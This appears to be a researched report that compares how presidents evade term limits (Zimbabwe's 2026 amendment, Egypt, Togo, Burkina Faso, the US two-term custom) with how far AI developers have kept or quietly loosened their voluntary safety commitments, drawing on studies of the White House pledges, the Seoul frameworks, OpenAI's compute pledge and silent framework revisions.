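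Opponents went to court before parliament had voted. On 17 June 2026 the Constitutional Court rejected two cases without deciding whether the bill violated section 328(7). In one, six veterans of the liberation war argued that Mnangagwa had a conflict of interest when he presided over the cabinet's discussions of the bill. Munyoro's *CAB3 clears Constitutional Court hurdle* reports that the judges found his duties to uphold and obey the constitution too broad to support the kind of case the veterans had brought. In the other, Prince Dubeko Sibanda, a former legislator, tried to halt the parliamentary process. The court found his case premature, ZimLive reports.

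The Senate passed the bill by 75 votes to four on 24 June, and the National Assembly accepted the Senate's changes by 226 to 41 six days later, according to ZimLive's *Mnangagwa signs law extending his rule to 2030, scrapping direct presidential vote* (2026). Mnangagwa signed it on 7 July. allAfrica's *Zimbabwe: Mnangagwa Signs CAB3 Into Law* (2026) confirms that the published Act applies the seven-year term to the sitting president.

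Veritas, a Zimbabwean legal group, argues in *CONSTITUTION WATCH 8/2026* (2026) that the Act is not in force because the president could not lawfully sign it without a referendum. Sibanda returned to the Constitutional Court after the signing, and on 18 November the judges heard his argument about section 328(7) and reserved judgment. According to allAfrica's *Zimbabwe: Constitutional Court Reserves Judgment in Challenges to Mnangagwa's Term Extension* (2026), his lawyer, Lovemore Madhuku, told reporters that parliament's side had argued that "notwithstanding" did override the section's requirements. If his account is accurate, that argument contradicts what the minister told the Senate in June. A week after the hearing, the court postponed two more challenges, according to Pindula News' *Constitutional Court postpones MDC, war veterans’ CAB3 challenges* (2026).

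### Breaking the rule in writing

Böckenförde knows of only one precedent for such an open override. Egypt's constitution made its presidential term limits unamendable, but in 2019 the government amended them. The change lengthened terms from four years to six, added two years to President Abdel Fattah el-Sisi's then-current term and allowed him a third. The relevant court considered itself unable to review the amendment because voters had approved it in a referendum.

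Egypt's government therefore used a referendum to get past an unamendable clause, while Zimbabwe's avoided a referendum and relied on parliament. Opponents in Zimbabwe have better legal prospects, at least on paper, because the Constitutional Court there has reviewed amendments before and sometimes ruled against the government. The African Charter on Democracy, Elections and Governance, which Zimbabwe has ratified and Egypt never signed, also prohibits constitutional changes that infringe the principles of democratic change of government.

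Both cases partly depart from what Versteeg and colleagues found for the years up to 2018, when presidents who wanted to stay in office always worked through the constitution's own rules. Zimbabwe's government still consulted the public, assembled its two-thirds majorities and offered a legal theory, but its amendment names the protection it breaks, which is new.

Togo's government instead kept the term limit on the presidency in 2024 but adopted a new constitution that made the office largely ceremonial. Executive power moved to the president of the council of ministers, whom parliament chooses and who has no term limit. Faure Gnassingbé, president since 2005, took the new post in 2025, so even a perfectly enforced limit on the presidency would no longer constrain him. Drafters can prevent this only by attaching the limit to the powers a person holds, whatever the title of the office.

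### Why one escape leads to another

An escape can also weaken the limits that come after it. Elkins calls this a non-compliance cycle and looks for it in Latin America, where nearly every country has had term limits since independence. He read 245 of the 271 constitutions written in the region since 1801 and combined them with data on leaders' time in office. He found 41 overstays since 1860, and only Mexico, Cuba and the Dominican Republic had none.

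In 13 of the 41 cases, an amendment or a new constitution extended the limit. In another 14, the country adopted a new constitution during the overstay without changing the limit, and Elkins thinks presidents probably used it to restart the count. The other 14 had no connection to any constitutional text. Court rulings, which Elkins did not study, may explain some of these, but he suspects many of the presidents simply ignored the rule.

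He proposes several ways one escape encourages another. Presidents imitate each other, and when a president breaks a central rule, the rest of the constitution looks optional. Replacing a constitution does further harm because citizens can resist a president together only if they agree on which limit he has broken. They learn these limits over years, often at school, and they have to start again under a new constitution.

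The statistics are consistent with this account, but they don't directly show that one evasion causes the next. Among 1,898 leaders worldwide between 1875 and 2006, the odds of presiding over a new constitution were about four times as high for those who overstayed, after controlling for time in office. Part of that link exists because many presidents used a new constitution to overstay. Frequent constitutional replacement, in turn, only weakly predicts overstaying. Elkins estimates that moving from the United States' rate of replacement to Haiti's, one of the highest, raises the risk of an overstay by a factor of 1.5, but the coefficient he reports implies only about 1.3.

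Zimbabwe offers more direct evidence of imitation. The minister called the judges' clause of 2021 a "settled and approved constitutional template", and told senators that Guinea had lengthened its presidential term from five years to seven in September 2025. Jain reports in *Rewriting Presidential Tenure* that Uganda's legislators are now considering the same change. The pattern is not inevitable, since Jain also reports that Kenya rejected a proposal to extend terms.

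### What drafting can do

In Zimbabwe, the no-benefit rule made evasion harder. Mnangagwa's allies had to choose between a referendum they might lose and an override that anyone could read in the bill. They chose the override, which gave their opponents a precise legal ground to challenge it. The June case failed partly because it lacked such a ground. The judges would not enforce a general duty to obey the constitution, whereas section 328(7) specifies which changes may not benefit which people.

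But a court can still avoid applying a precise rule by finding that a case was brought too early or in the wrong court. According to Madhuku, the government's lawyers mostly argued in November that Sibanda could not bring his case directly to the Constitutional Court. Drafters could make a rule harder to avoid in this way by specifying who can sue, in which court, and before what step the judges must decide. In Zimbabwe, a ruling before the president signed the new rules would have been more useful than one that comes after they have been in force for months.

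An AI developer's charter could include similar devices. A no-benefit rule might mean that a loosened danger threshold applies only to models whose training starts after the change. The developer could still correct a threshold it had set too low, but it could not use the change to release a model that had just crossed the old one. As in Zimbabwe, the rule would be much weaker if the people it constrained could override it by adding a "notwithstanding" clause and nobody outside could stop them.

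## Why do some presidents leave on time?

About two-thirds of the presidents who have reached their term limit since 2000 left without trying to evade it. Some were ready to go. Others seem to have left because they expected their own allies or large crowds to resist an attempt to stay. Courts have rarely stopped a president unless allies or crowds also resisted. Presidents lose approval when they break their word, but there is little evidence that this alone makes them leave, and they have often broken personal promises to step down.

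### A simple decision rule

Suppose a president nearing his limit weighs what he could gain and lose by trying to stay. He complies if:

*chance of success × value of staying < (chance of failure × loss on failing) + audience cost of trying*

Each amount is a comparison with leaving on time.

- The chance of success is the president's own estimate of how likely he is to keep power if he tries. The chance of failure is the remainder.
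- The value of staying is how much better off he would be in office than in retirement. It includes power and income, and also safety if he might face prosecution after leaving.
- The loss on failing is how much worse off he would be after a failed attempt than after an orderly exit. He might have to flee the country, or merely retire with a damaged reputation.
- The audience cost is the price of publicly going back on his word, which he pays whether or not he succeeds.

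Suppose a president values staying at 100, would lose 60 if he tried and failed, and would incur an audience cost of 10 for trying, whether or not he succeeded (all invented numbers). If he thinks his chance of success is 50 percent, he expects to gain 50 and lose 40, so he tries. At 40 percent, he expects to gain 40 and lose 46, so he leaves. His break-even chance is (loss from failing + audience cost) / (value of staying + loss from failing), which is 70/160, or about 44 percent. The table shows how this chance changes when one of the numbers changes.

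| Change to the example | Chance of success he needs before he tries |
|---|---|
| None | 44% |
| Audience cost falls from 10 to 0 | 38% |
| Audience cost rises from 10 to 30 | 56% |
| Value of staying falls from 100 to 70 | 54% |
| Loss on failing rises from 60 to 120 | 59% |

The rule helps explain why most attempts to stay succeed, since presidents with poor odds mostly don't try, as Versteeg and colleagues also argue. Presidents who are ready to retire anyway would gain nothing from staying or be worse off, so nobody needs to enforce the limit on them.

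### Popular resistance

Versteeg and colleagues count fifteen failed attempts to amend a term limit and attribute twelve of them to resistance that the president had not expected. Presidents in authoritarian countries easily misjudge their chances because people hide their opinions from pollsters and officials, which the economist Timur Kuran calls preference falsification. A small protest can then grow quickly as people discover how many others share their view. Four of the twelve presidents backed down soon after they met opposition. The other eight persisted, often harassing their opponents, and caused serious unrest.

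Blaise Compaoré of Burkina Faso, who took power in a coup in 1987, was one of the eight. The country scrapped its term limit in 1997 and adopted a new one in 2000, but he successfully argued that the new limit did not count his earlier terms. By 2014 he appeared to have enough votes in parliament to extend his time again without a referendum. But prominent allies had left him that January to form their own party, and a protest movement called Le Balai Citoyen ("the citizens' broom") had formed, modeled on one in Senegal. Its rallying cry was "Hands off my Constitution" (Dixon and Landau 2020, *Constitutional End Games*). Tens of thousands of people protested, and some of them burned the parliament building. The army then forced Compaoré to resign about a year before his term was due to end. It took power itself, but continued protests pushed it to allow an election in 2015.

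Compaoré's fall did not secure Burkina Faso's presidential term limit. The country had two more coups in 2022, and a January 2026 table in *Holding the Line*, a review by the US nonprofit National Democratic Institute, lists it among the countries where leaders have circumvented or removed the limit.

Protest also fails quite often, but a list of failed attempts to stay in power leaves those cases out. When Cameroon abolished its term limit in 2008, opposition legislators walked out and protests turned into riots. President Biya used force, dozens of people died, and the amendment passed. Grothe and Vaughan report that security forces in Burundi killed dozens of people who were protesting against Nkurunziza's third term in 2015, and he stayed in office. Biya and Nkurunziza kept enough support from their allies and armies, whereas the president of Burkina Faso had begun to lose his allies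 and his army would not save him.

### Parties and allies

A president who wants to extend his term needs the votes of other politicians, many of whom would like his job. A party that lets one person stay indefinitely blocks everyone else's promotion, so parties often develop their own rules about taking turns.

In Zambia, President Chiluba could not get a third term in 2001 even though, according to NDI, his party held 87 percent of the seats in parliament. Dixon and Landau report that 59 of his party's legislators, including the vice president, signed a pledge to oppose it. In Nigeria, members of President Olusegun Obasanjo's own party helped the Senate block a third term in 2006. The vote in Malawi that fell three short in 2002 would have succeeded if eight of President Muluzi's own legislators had supported him. Some businessmen also wanted Muluzi gone because they hoped a new president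 would give them more government contracts.

Defectors like these were not necessarily more principled than the presidents they stopped, so this check can work even when few politicians care about the constitution. It works less well where the president decides who gets promoted, or where everyone around him would fall with him. NDI argues that large coalitions of civil society groups in Zambia, Nigeria and Malawi made it easier for legislators to defy the president.

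Indonesia is a recent example of resistance from within a ruling coalition. Joko Widodo left office on time in 2024, at the end of his second and last term, and Grothe and Vaughan write that key power brokers in his coalition prevented him from seeking a third. But the coalition let his family stay close to power. One of his sons was elected vice president after the Constitutional Court effectively created an exception to the minimum age for candidates that allowed him to run.

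### Courts

Between 2000 and 2018, only one court, Colombia's Constitutional Court, stopped a president from getting around his term limit. It had allowed the amendment that let President Uribe run for a second term, but in February 2010 it rejected a referendum on a third, even though Congress had approved the referendum and Uribe's approval rating was, by some reports, around 90 percent.

The judges gave two reasons. By seven votes to two, they found procedural defects, which the government could perhaps have repaired. By five votes to four, they also held that a third term would change the constitution so deeply as to replace it, which only a constituent assembly could do. This was partly because a president who stayed that long could appoint many of the officials meant to check him. Uribe stepped down, but President Tandja of Niger had responded to a similar ruling the year before by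 replacing the court, so a ruling stops a president only if he thinks that defying it would fail or harm him too much.

Courts more often help a president evade term limits than stop him. Versteeg and colleagues found that courts played some part in 30 percent of successful evasions, and they advise opponents to build broad protest movements instead of relying on judges. This may understate the effect of independent courts, because a president who expects judges to block him may never try, and such cases would go unrecorded.

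Senegal has since provided a second success. In February 2024 President Sall tried to postpone the election that would choose his successor. The Constitutional Council blocked the delay, and Senegal voted in March. In 2012 the council had let President Wade run for a third term, and voters had to remove him. NDI credits massive public opposition with strengthening the judges' resolve in 2024. If that is right, the court and the protesters strengthened each other. The ruling gave protesters a legal decision to defend, and the protests made it riskier for Sall to ignore it.

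### Life after office

A president who leaves on time is certain to lose power, while the benefit to his reputation is small or uncertain. Dixon and Landau call this an "end game" problem. A politician has a reason to obey most constitutional rules, because he will need his opponents to obey them later. That reason is much weaker for a president who can never return to office.

The political scientist Alexander Baturo argues that presidents are more likely to overstay where office is a source of wealth and where a former president risks prosecution. Both raise the value of staying in the decision rule. Versteeg and colleagues cite work by Alexandre Debs, who found that leaders are more willing to step down if they know they will be treated well afterwards.

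A president might worry about being prosecuted after leaving office. Mohamed Ould Abdel Aziz of Mauritania stepped aside in 2019, even though members of his party had petitioned to remove the presidential term limit, and a court later sent him to prison for corruption. By contrast, Burundi's parliament voted in January 2020 to give Nkurunziza a villa and about $530,000 when he retired. Pensions, staff and security can make leaving easier. Protection from prosecution can too, but it also rewards the presidents with the most wrongdoing to hide.

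Dixon and Landau would instead let presidents return after at least one term out of office. A president who may come back gives up less by leaving, and while he is away his rivals can build up their own support. But he could govern through a successor until he returns, as Putin did, so Dixon and Landau also want constitutions to limit rule through relatives and close associates.

### Agreeing on what counts as a breach

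Even people who all dislike what a president is doing may fail to stop him, because each is afraid of protesting alone. The political scientist Barry Weingast analysed this problem in 1997. A simple example has two groups and a president who will back down only if both protest. Each group loses 1 if it protests and gains 3 if the president is stopped (again, these numbers are invented). A group can expect to gain from protesting only if it believes there is more than a one-in-three chance that the other will join, so both may stay at home even if both want him stopped.

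The president can make it even harder for the two groups to resist him together by treating one well while he abuses the other. Weingast's solution is a rule that both groups recognise as a limit on what he may do. If he breaks it, each group knows that the other has seen the breach too, and so has reason to expect the other to join it in resisting him.

Term limits are well suited to constraining presidents because they are clear. Versteeg and colleagues contrast them with vaguer rights such as free speech, which China's constitution guarantees and its government routinely violates without amending the text. But the government did amend the constitution to remove the presidential term limit for Xi Jinping, even though he was unlikely to meet any resistance if he ignored it.

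Weingast's argument also explains why presidents work so hard to find a legal way to stay in office. If a court accepts that an early term did not count, or a minister argues that longer terms are not extra terms, citizens can no longer be sure that others see a breach. The drawback for the president is that a bill or referendum has a date, so his opponents know when to act.

Agreement makes protests more likely and larger, but it doesn't protect people from soldiers, as the deaths in Cameroon and Burundi show. Whether protest is enough to make a president leave depends on who will use force for the president.

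### The cost of breaking one's word

In 1994, the political scientist James Fearon developed the idea of audience costs to explain how governments make their threats believable. If a leader publicly threatens war and then backs down, voters may punish him for damaging the country's credibility. His opponent knows this and has more reason to take the threat seriously. Audience costs include only the punishment for breaking the leader's word, not any punishment for an outcome voters dislike. The same distinction applies to a president who overstays his term, because people may be angry that he lied or may just want him gone.

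Audience costs are hard to observe in real crises, because leaders who expect large ones avoid making threats they might not carry out. Tomz (2007), in *Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations*, dealt with this by running experiments in opinion surveys. Respondents read about a country that had invaded its neighbour. In one version the US president stayed out, and in another he threatened to send troops and then did not. The United States did not fight in either version, so a difference in approval must come from the empty threat.

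Tomz also varied details such as the invader's motive and military strength. The president lost approval for the empty threat across a wide range of conditions, and lost more if he had escalated further before backing down. When respondents explained their disapproval, 72 percent objected that he had said one thing and done another. The figure falls to 61 percent if we exclude those who thought he had incompetently misread the situation. In *The Political Costs of Crisis Bargaining*, Trager reports further survey experiments in which a president could lose more approval by backing down than by fighting the war.

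A promise to leave office is a promise of restraint, which is nearly the opposite of a threat. *Backing Out or Backing In?* (Levy, McKoy and colleagues, 2015) tested promises of restraint in an experiment with 2,226 people. Some of them read about a president who promised to stay out of a war and then joined it. He lost support, though less than a president who threatened to fight and then stayed out. Both lost less support if they said new information had changed their minds, but this explanation helped the president who dropped a threat more.

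Snyder and Borghard (2011), in *The Cost of Empty Threats*, doubt that audience costs matter much outside surveys. They looked for them in international crises since 1945, including Suez and the Cuban missile crisis, and found hardly any. Leaders usually kept their threats vague enough to back out of. The public cared more about whether a policy was good than about whether it matched what the leader had said, and it cared about national honour whether or not he had made a threat. The authoritarian governments being threatened did not seem to reason about voters as the theory requires.

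Defenders of the theory can reply that audience costs will always be hidden in historical records, because leaders who fear them avoid bluffing. Snyder and Borghard accept that leaders avoid reckless bluffs but think they do so mainly because bluffing is bad policy.

A newer experiment addresses whether opponents notice audience costs. In *Audience costs in the eyes of an adversary*, Takei, Moon and Imada (2026) asked 1,404 Americans to judge how people in a hostile country would see their own leader. The respondents expected the leader's approval to be 28.6 percentage points lower if he had made an empty threat than if he had made none, with no significant difference between a democracy and a dictatorship. This only partly answers Snyder and Borghard, because they were writing about authoritarian leaders and the respondents were ordinary Americans.

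Experimental evidence also supports the objection that people care more about policy than consistency. In *Promises or Policies?*, Chaudoin (2012) found that people with firm views on a policy react little when a leader is inconsistent about it. A popular president's supporters usually have a firm view that he should stay, so the presidents with the best chance of staying past their term limits may lose the least public support by trying.

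Presidents can further reduce the backlash they face for staying in office. Kagame had no promise to break because he kept his plans to himself until after Rwanda's referendum. Controlling the press also helps, since voters cannot punish what they do not hear about. *Democratic Peace, Domestic Audience Costs, and Political Communication* (Potter and Baum, 2010) argues that audience cost theory implicitly assumes a free press.

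### The American two-term custom

For most of its history the United States had no law limiting how long a president could serve, only a custom that nobody should serve more than two terms. George Washington retired after his second term in 1797, mostly because he wanted to go home. Thomas Jefferson turned this example into a principle in 1807, when he declined to run again and warned that a president without a limit could end up ruling for life. No president served a third term until Franklin Roosevelt won one in 1940.

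The two-term custom looks less impressive given how rarely it was tested. Only eight presidents completed two terms before Franklin Roosevelt, and several were old or unpopular by the end. The most serious early challenge came from Ulysses Grant. He left office in 1877, after the House of Representatives had voted 233 to 18 that breaking the custom would be unwise and unpatriotic, but sought the Republican nomination again three years later. He led through most of 35 ballots at the party's convention but never reached a majority, and the delegates chose James Garfield on the 36th. Many delegates had other reasons to oppose Grant, including the scandals of his presidency, but the custom gave his rivals an objection they could share.

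Theodore Roosevelt became president in 1901, after an assassin killed William McKinley six months into McKinley's second term, and won a term of his own in 1904. On election night he added a personal promise to the two-term custom, announcing that he would under no circumstances accept another nomination. He said the custom concerned the substance of two terms and not the form, which ruled out the argument that his first three and a half years didn't count. He kept his word in 1908, when he could probably have won.

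Theodore Roosevelt kept his promise not to seek a third term when he stood aside in 1908. By 1912 he had fallen out with his successor, William Taft, and he ran again. He now said he had only meant to rule out a third term in a row. The Republicans renominated Taft, so Roosevelt ran for a new party. He finished ahead of Taft but lost to Woodrow Wilson.

Franklin Roosevelt ran for a third term in 1940, a few months after Germany conquered France. His opponents campaigned on the two-term custom, and his share of the vote fell from 61 percent in 1936 to 55 percent. Some of that fall may have been an audience cost, but he still carried 38 of the 48 states. Voters who wanted him to handle the war evidently cared more about that than about the custom. He won a fourth term in 1944 and died in office the following April.

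Dixon and Landau note that the formal two-term limit dates only from the Twenty-Second Amendment, which Congress passed in 1947 and the states ratified in 1951. The amendment exempted Harry Truman, who was then president, so no sitting president had to give up anything. The two-term custom had lasted about 140 years while parties and voters would enforce it, and it failed at the first election in which a popular president had a persuasive reason to stay.

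### Presidents who promised to leave

Yoweri Museveni took power in Uganda in 1986 and said that Africa's problem was "leaders who want to overstay in power." He was criticizing other leaders, but in his 2001 campaign he promised that his own next term would be his last. Parliament removed the term limit before that term ended, and in January 2026 he won a seventh election. Mnangagwa also failed to keep his promise to follow Zimbabwe's constitution to the letter.

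Alassane Ouattara of Côte d'Ivoire had a better excuse for breaking his promise. In March 2020 he announced that he would not seek a third term and backed his prime minister, Amadou Gon Coulibaly, to succeed him. Gon Coulibaly died in July. A month later Ouattara declared that he would run after all, calling the death a case of force majeure and arguing that a new constitution had reset his term count. The death did change the circumstances, and if asked in March, he might have made an exception for it. But his party could have picked another candidate, and the excuse no longer applied by 2025, when he ran for a fourth term and won.

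Some presidents do keep such promises. Nkurunziza changed Burundi's constitution in 2018 in a way that could have let him stay until 2034, but he swore to step down in 2020. Observers quoted by Versteeg and colleagues feared that he would find a way around his promise. He did not stand, though by then parliament had voted to give him a villa, and he died shortly before he was due to hand over power. In Botswana, President Mokgweetsi Masisi accepted a "term limits baton" from civil society groups in 2022 as a sign that he would respect the limit. His promise was never tested, because his party lost the 2024 election before he reached the limit.

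Nelson Mandela is the best-known president who kept a promise to leave. He took office in South Africa in 1994, at 75, and said he would serve only one term although the constitution allowed two. He would almost certainly have won again in 1999. But he had already handed much of the daily work of government to his deputy, Thabo Mbeki, and he seemed ready to retire. He gave up far less by keeping his promise than Museveni would have.

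## How much of what they promised have AI developers done?

Going by the evidence they have published, AI companies did about half of what they promised the White House in 2023. Of the twenty companies that promised in Seoul to publish a safety framework, twelve had done so by the end of 2025. OpenAI promised a fifth of its computing power for research on controlling very advanced AI but seems to have delivered only a small fraction of that. Most of these promises required a company to do things like run tests or publish a document, which should be easier than pausing work on its main product.

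### The White House commitments

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight promises to the Biden administration in July 2023. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. The White House set no penalty for breaking the promises and no procedure for checking whether companies kept them.

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) broke the eight promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company has a programme to detect insider threats. They looked for evidence in each of the 16 companies' own publications up to the end of 2024, and ignored leaks and press reports. Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 76 percent, and the whole team settled the rest.

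The average company scored 52 percent. OpenAI scored highest with 83 percent, or 25 of the 30 indicators, and Apple scored lowest with 13 percent. The table gives the average score for each promise, with the promises summarised from the White House fact sheet in AGORA's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023).

| What the companies promised | Average score |
|---|---|
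| Help users recognise AI-generated audio and images | 92% |
| Report publicly what their models can and cannot do | 64% |
| Prioritise research on risks to society | 55% |
| Share information about risks with each other and with governments | 53% |
| Test models for dangerous flaws before release, partly with outside experts | 35% |
| Use AI to help address society's greatest challenges | 35% |
| Help outsiders find and report vulnerabilities | 34% |
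| Protect unreleased model weights from hackers and insiders | 17% |

Eleven of the 16 companies scored zero on protecting their weights. (One table in the paper credits Palantir with all three security indicators, which would raise the average to 23 percent, but the text lists Palantir among the eleven.)

The companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69 percent, while those that signed in September averaged 45 percent. Both groups had more than 15 months to act before the scoring, so Wang and colleagues suspect that the promises suited the first group's existing business better. Some later signatories hardly develop models at all. Signing early probably made little difference in itself. Six of the seven early signatories belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry safety association, and those six scored highest of all the companies. Inflection, the only early signatory outside the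 forum, scored 37 percent, below the September average.

### Breach or secrecy?

A company scored zero on an indicator whenever the researchers found no adequate public evidence, whether it had broken its promise or kept it without publishing evidence. Only one of the eight promises, the one on public reporting, required companies to publish anything. A company that did 80 percent of what it promised and published evidence for two-thirds of that would score 53 percent, the same as a company that did 53 percent and published evidence for all of it.

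Secrecy probably distorts the figure for weight security most. Developers have commercial reasons to protect their weights from rivals, and describing their defences in detail could help an attacker. The 17 percent therefore very likely understates what companies do. But at least one company publicly met each of the three security indicators, so the others could probably have disclosed something too.

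Promises by Chinese developers are also hard to check. In December 2024 seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, promised to assess the safety of their models before releasing them. DeepSeek has reportedly tested its models for hacking ability and self-replication without publishing the results, according to Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*. A scorer who relied on public evidence would give DeepSeek no credit for those tests.

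Some of the scores on the White House commitments are too generous. Fourteen of the sixteen companies got full marks for helping users recognise AI-generated content, but eight of those fourteen don't make models that produce audio or images, so the promise did not apply to them. Meta got credit for protecting children because it works with child-safety organisations, even though the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

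These scores describe 2023 and 2024, and no later study seems to have scored the same promises. The closest substitute is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), for which seven outside experts graded nine companies on evidence up to 3 June 2026. Anthropic got a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C, and Meta got a D+. The experts applied their own standards of good practice, so a poor grade doesn't mean that a company broke a promise. These four companies rank in the same order as in the White House scoring, except that Anthropic and OpenAI swap places.

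### The Seoul commitments

The companies that signed the Seoul commitments in May 2024 each promised to publish a safety framework before the next AI summit, in France in February 2025. This promise is easier to check because it requires a document by a set date. According to the text in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each framework must set risk thresholds and explain how the company will keep risks below them. The companies also pledged not to develop or deploy a model if they cannot keep its risks below those thresholds.

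Sloan (2024) pointed out in *Tech companies have agreed to an AI ‘kill switch’* that the agreement had no legal weight and defined no specific thresholds. Each company sets its own thresholds and judges its own models against them. A company would therefore break the pledge openly only if it announced that a model was too dangerous and then went ahead with it anyway. Outsiders can check much more easily whether a company has published a framework.

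Many companies missed the deadline or did only part of what they had promised. On 19 February 2025, nine days after the deadline, the watchdog group The Midas Project (2025) reported that ten of the sixteen original signatories had not publicly fulfilled every part of the promise. It gave six of them an F, and its highest grade was a B-, for Anthropic. METR checked only whether companies had a framework, and by March it had found twelve that did, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. By then, four more companies had signed the commitments.

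The number of published frameworks then stopped rising. Zhang and colleagues still counted twelve in December 2025, so eight of the twenty signatories had not published one. The eight included all three Chinese signatories, Zhipu (now Z.ai), MiniMax and 01.ai. The consequences of missing the deadline were apparently too small to make these companies publish a framework late.

Five of the seven signatories covered by the Future of Life Institute's index had published a framework by June 2026, according to the index. Z.ai and the French developer Mistral had not. The index lists only Anthropic and Meta as having put most of their frameworks into practice, based partly on the companies' own accounts. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI were still implementing theirs two years after signing. Publishing a framework is also weaker evidence of a company's good faith than it once was, because California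 has required large developers to publish one since January 2026.

A published framework doesn't necessarily meet the commitments the companies made in Seoul. The Seoul text adds that "It should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached." *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the twelve frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34 percent, and Cohere lowest, at 8 percent. The median was 18 percent.

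These criteria measure what a company commits to on paper, not whether it follows through. Every company scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk it would accept. Many thresholds depend on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" that aren't defined in measurable terms, and most companies use phrases such as "may consider" for important steps like pausing development. This vagueness makes it hard for outsiders to show that a company has crossed one of its own thresholds. The criteria are demanding for such a young industry, but inexperience explains only part of these weaknesses, since a company that copied the best practice of its peers on every criterion would score 51 percent.

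The promise not to develop or deploy a model that is too dangerous has also become weaker in practice. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all since weakened or dropped their pledges to pause unilaterally.

### OpenAI's promise of computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI created a Superalignment team to work out how people could control AI far more capable than themselves. It promised the effort "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years".

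OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to its Superalignment team, which lasted ten months. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites six people familiar with the team's work, who said it never received anything close to that amount. Senior managers routinely rejected its requests for extra processors. OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, after both of its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, had resigned. Leike wrote publicly that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". A later New Yorker investigation, summarised by Tech Brew, put the team's share at 1 or 2%, on the company's oldest hardware.

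One of Kahn's sources said that the team never learned how OpenAI would calculate the 20 percent. If the company had 100 units of computing power in July 2023, the promise could have meant 20 units a year for four years. It could also have meant 20 units in total, provided either as 5 a year or as 1 or 2 a year for three years and the rest in the fourth. If OpenAI planned to provide most of it in the fourth year, a team that received 1 or 2 percent in its first year was on schedule. That defence became hard to sustain once OpenAI had disbanded the team. The company could in theory have used the rest for similar research elsewhere, but it didn't answer Kahn's questions.

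The promise should have become easier to keep over time, because it covered a share of the computing power OpenAI had in July 2023, not of what it acquired later. If the company's computing power doubled every year, the promised 20 percent would be only 5 percent of the total after two years.

The team depended heavily on Sutskever's influence inside the company. In November 2023 he voted with other board members to fire Sam Altman, the chief executive. Altman soon returned. Sutskever left the board and never came back to work. Five of Kahn's sources said the team's trouble getting computing power then grew worse, though another said the problem had existed from the start. With Sutskever gone, nobody on the team had enough standing to argue successfully for its share.

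Outsiders couldn't easily hold OpenAI to its promises either. Departing employees had to sign agreements under which they could lose their equity if they criticised the company. Kahn's sources spoke anonymously because they feared losing their jobs, their equity or both. Altman said that he had not known about the equity provision, and that OpenAI had never enforced it and was changing it. Such agreements can still keep a broken promise quiet and so reduce the public backlash against the company for breaking it.

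### Which kinds of promise did companies keep?

Companies may tend to keep promises that are cheap, commercially useful and easy to check. The indicator scores in Wang and colleagues suggest that commercial usefulness matters. All sixteen companies reported what their models can do, but only five published safety evaluations. Both can go in the same document, and outsiders can check both equally easily. The main difference is that impressive capabilities attract customers, while bad safety results may drive them away. Cost may also explain some of the gap, because a company has to run safety tests before it can publish the results.

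The scores for sharing information follow a similar pattern, with companies more willing to join a group than to share information they could have kept to themselves. All sixteen companies got credit for joining a forum on safety practices because they all belonged to a consortium that a US government agency had set up. Nine showed that they shared non-public information with other companies. Only Anthropic and OpenAI showed that they shared it with the government, through agreements that let the US AI Safety Institute examine their models.

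The companies were also more willing to do safety research than to give safety staff resources or authority. Twelve showed that they were advancing safety research, but only Google and Inflection showed that they had empowered their trust and safety teams. OpenAI got credit for research but not for empowering its teams, which is consistent with what happened to its Superalignment team.

Low cost alone does not seem to be enough to make companies keep a promise. Half of the companies scored zero on their promise to reward people who report flaws in AI systems, even though such rewards cost little for companies of this size and a company that offers them has good reason to advertise them. None got credit for helping citizens understand the technology, which also need not cost much, but that promise is worded so vaguely that the result is hard to interpret.

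The White House scores cannot show whether companies are more likely to keep promises that outsiders can check. A promise that leaves no public trace gets a low score even if the company kept it, so promises that are easy to check will look better kept. The Seoul deadline is a fairer test because anyone can see whether a framework exists. Writing one also cost little compared with training a model, but eight of twenty companies still had not done it by the end of 2025. Mistral's competitors had little reason to act when it failed to publish one, unlike the rivals of a president who stays past the end of a term.

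## How do AI developers loosen promises they have made?

AI developers usually loosen a promise by publishing a new version of the document that contains it. Sometimes they keep the text and interpret it in their own favour, or add an exception for when a rival is careless. They rarely need anyone else's agreement. They have announced some of the biggest changes, but their changelogs and blog posts leave out many others.

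### What the changelogs leave out

*Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) compared successive versions of developers' safety frameworks and checked whether the developers had told readers what they changed. Seven of the twelve developers with a framework had published more than one version. Zhu traced 710 commitments through twelve pairs of consecutive versions from those seven.

A change is material if it alters what a commitment requires, who must comply, when they must do so, or what the consequences are. Replacing "we will" with "we may" is a material change, while renumbering a section is not. Zhu sorted the material changes into three groups, using only what the developer had published about the revision.

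- A change is announced if a reader would learn that the commitment had changed and in which direction.
- It is partly announced if the developer named the commitment, or the area it belongs to, without explaining how it changed.
- It is silent if the developer did not mention even the area.

The strict silent revision rate is the share of material changes that are silent or only partly announced. The lenient rate counts only silent changes.

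Anthropic made 86 material changes to its policy between version 2.2 and version 3.0. It announced 28 of them, partly announced 31 and did not announce 27. The share not fully announced (the strict rate) is 67 percent, and the share not announced at all (the lenient rate) is 31 percent.

Google DeepMind only partly announced a change to one of its thresholds. The threshold used to refer to AI progress speeding up substantially, for example to twice the rate of 2020–2024. The next version referred only to "historical rates", with no figure or dates. The company announced that it had "sharpened" its definitions. In 2025, OpenAI replaced a commitment to keep enabling outside research and government access with a clause that left outside evaluation to its discretion. It did not include this change among the twelve items in its changelog.

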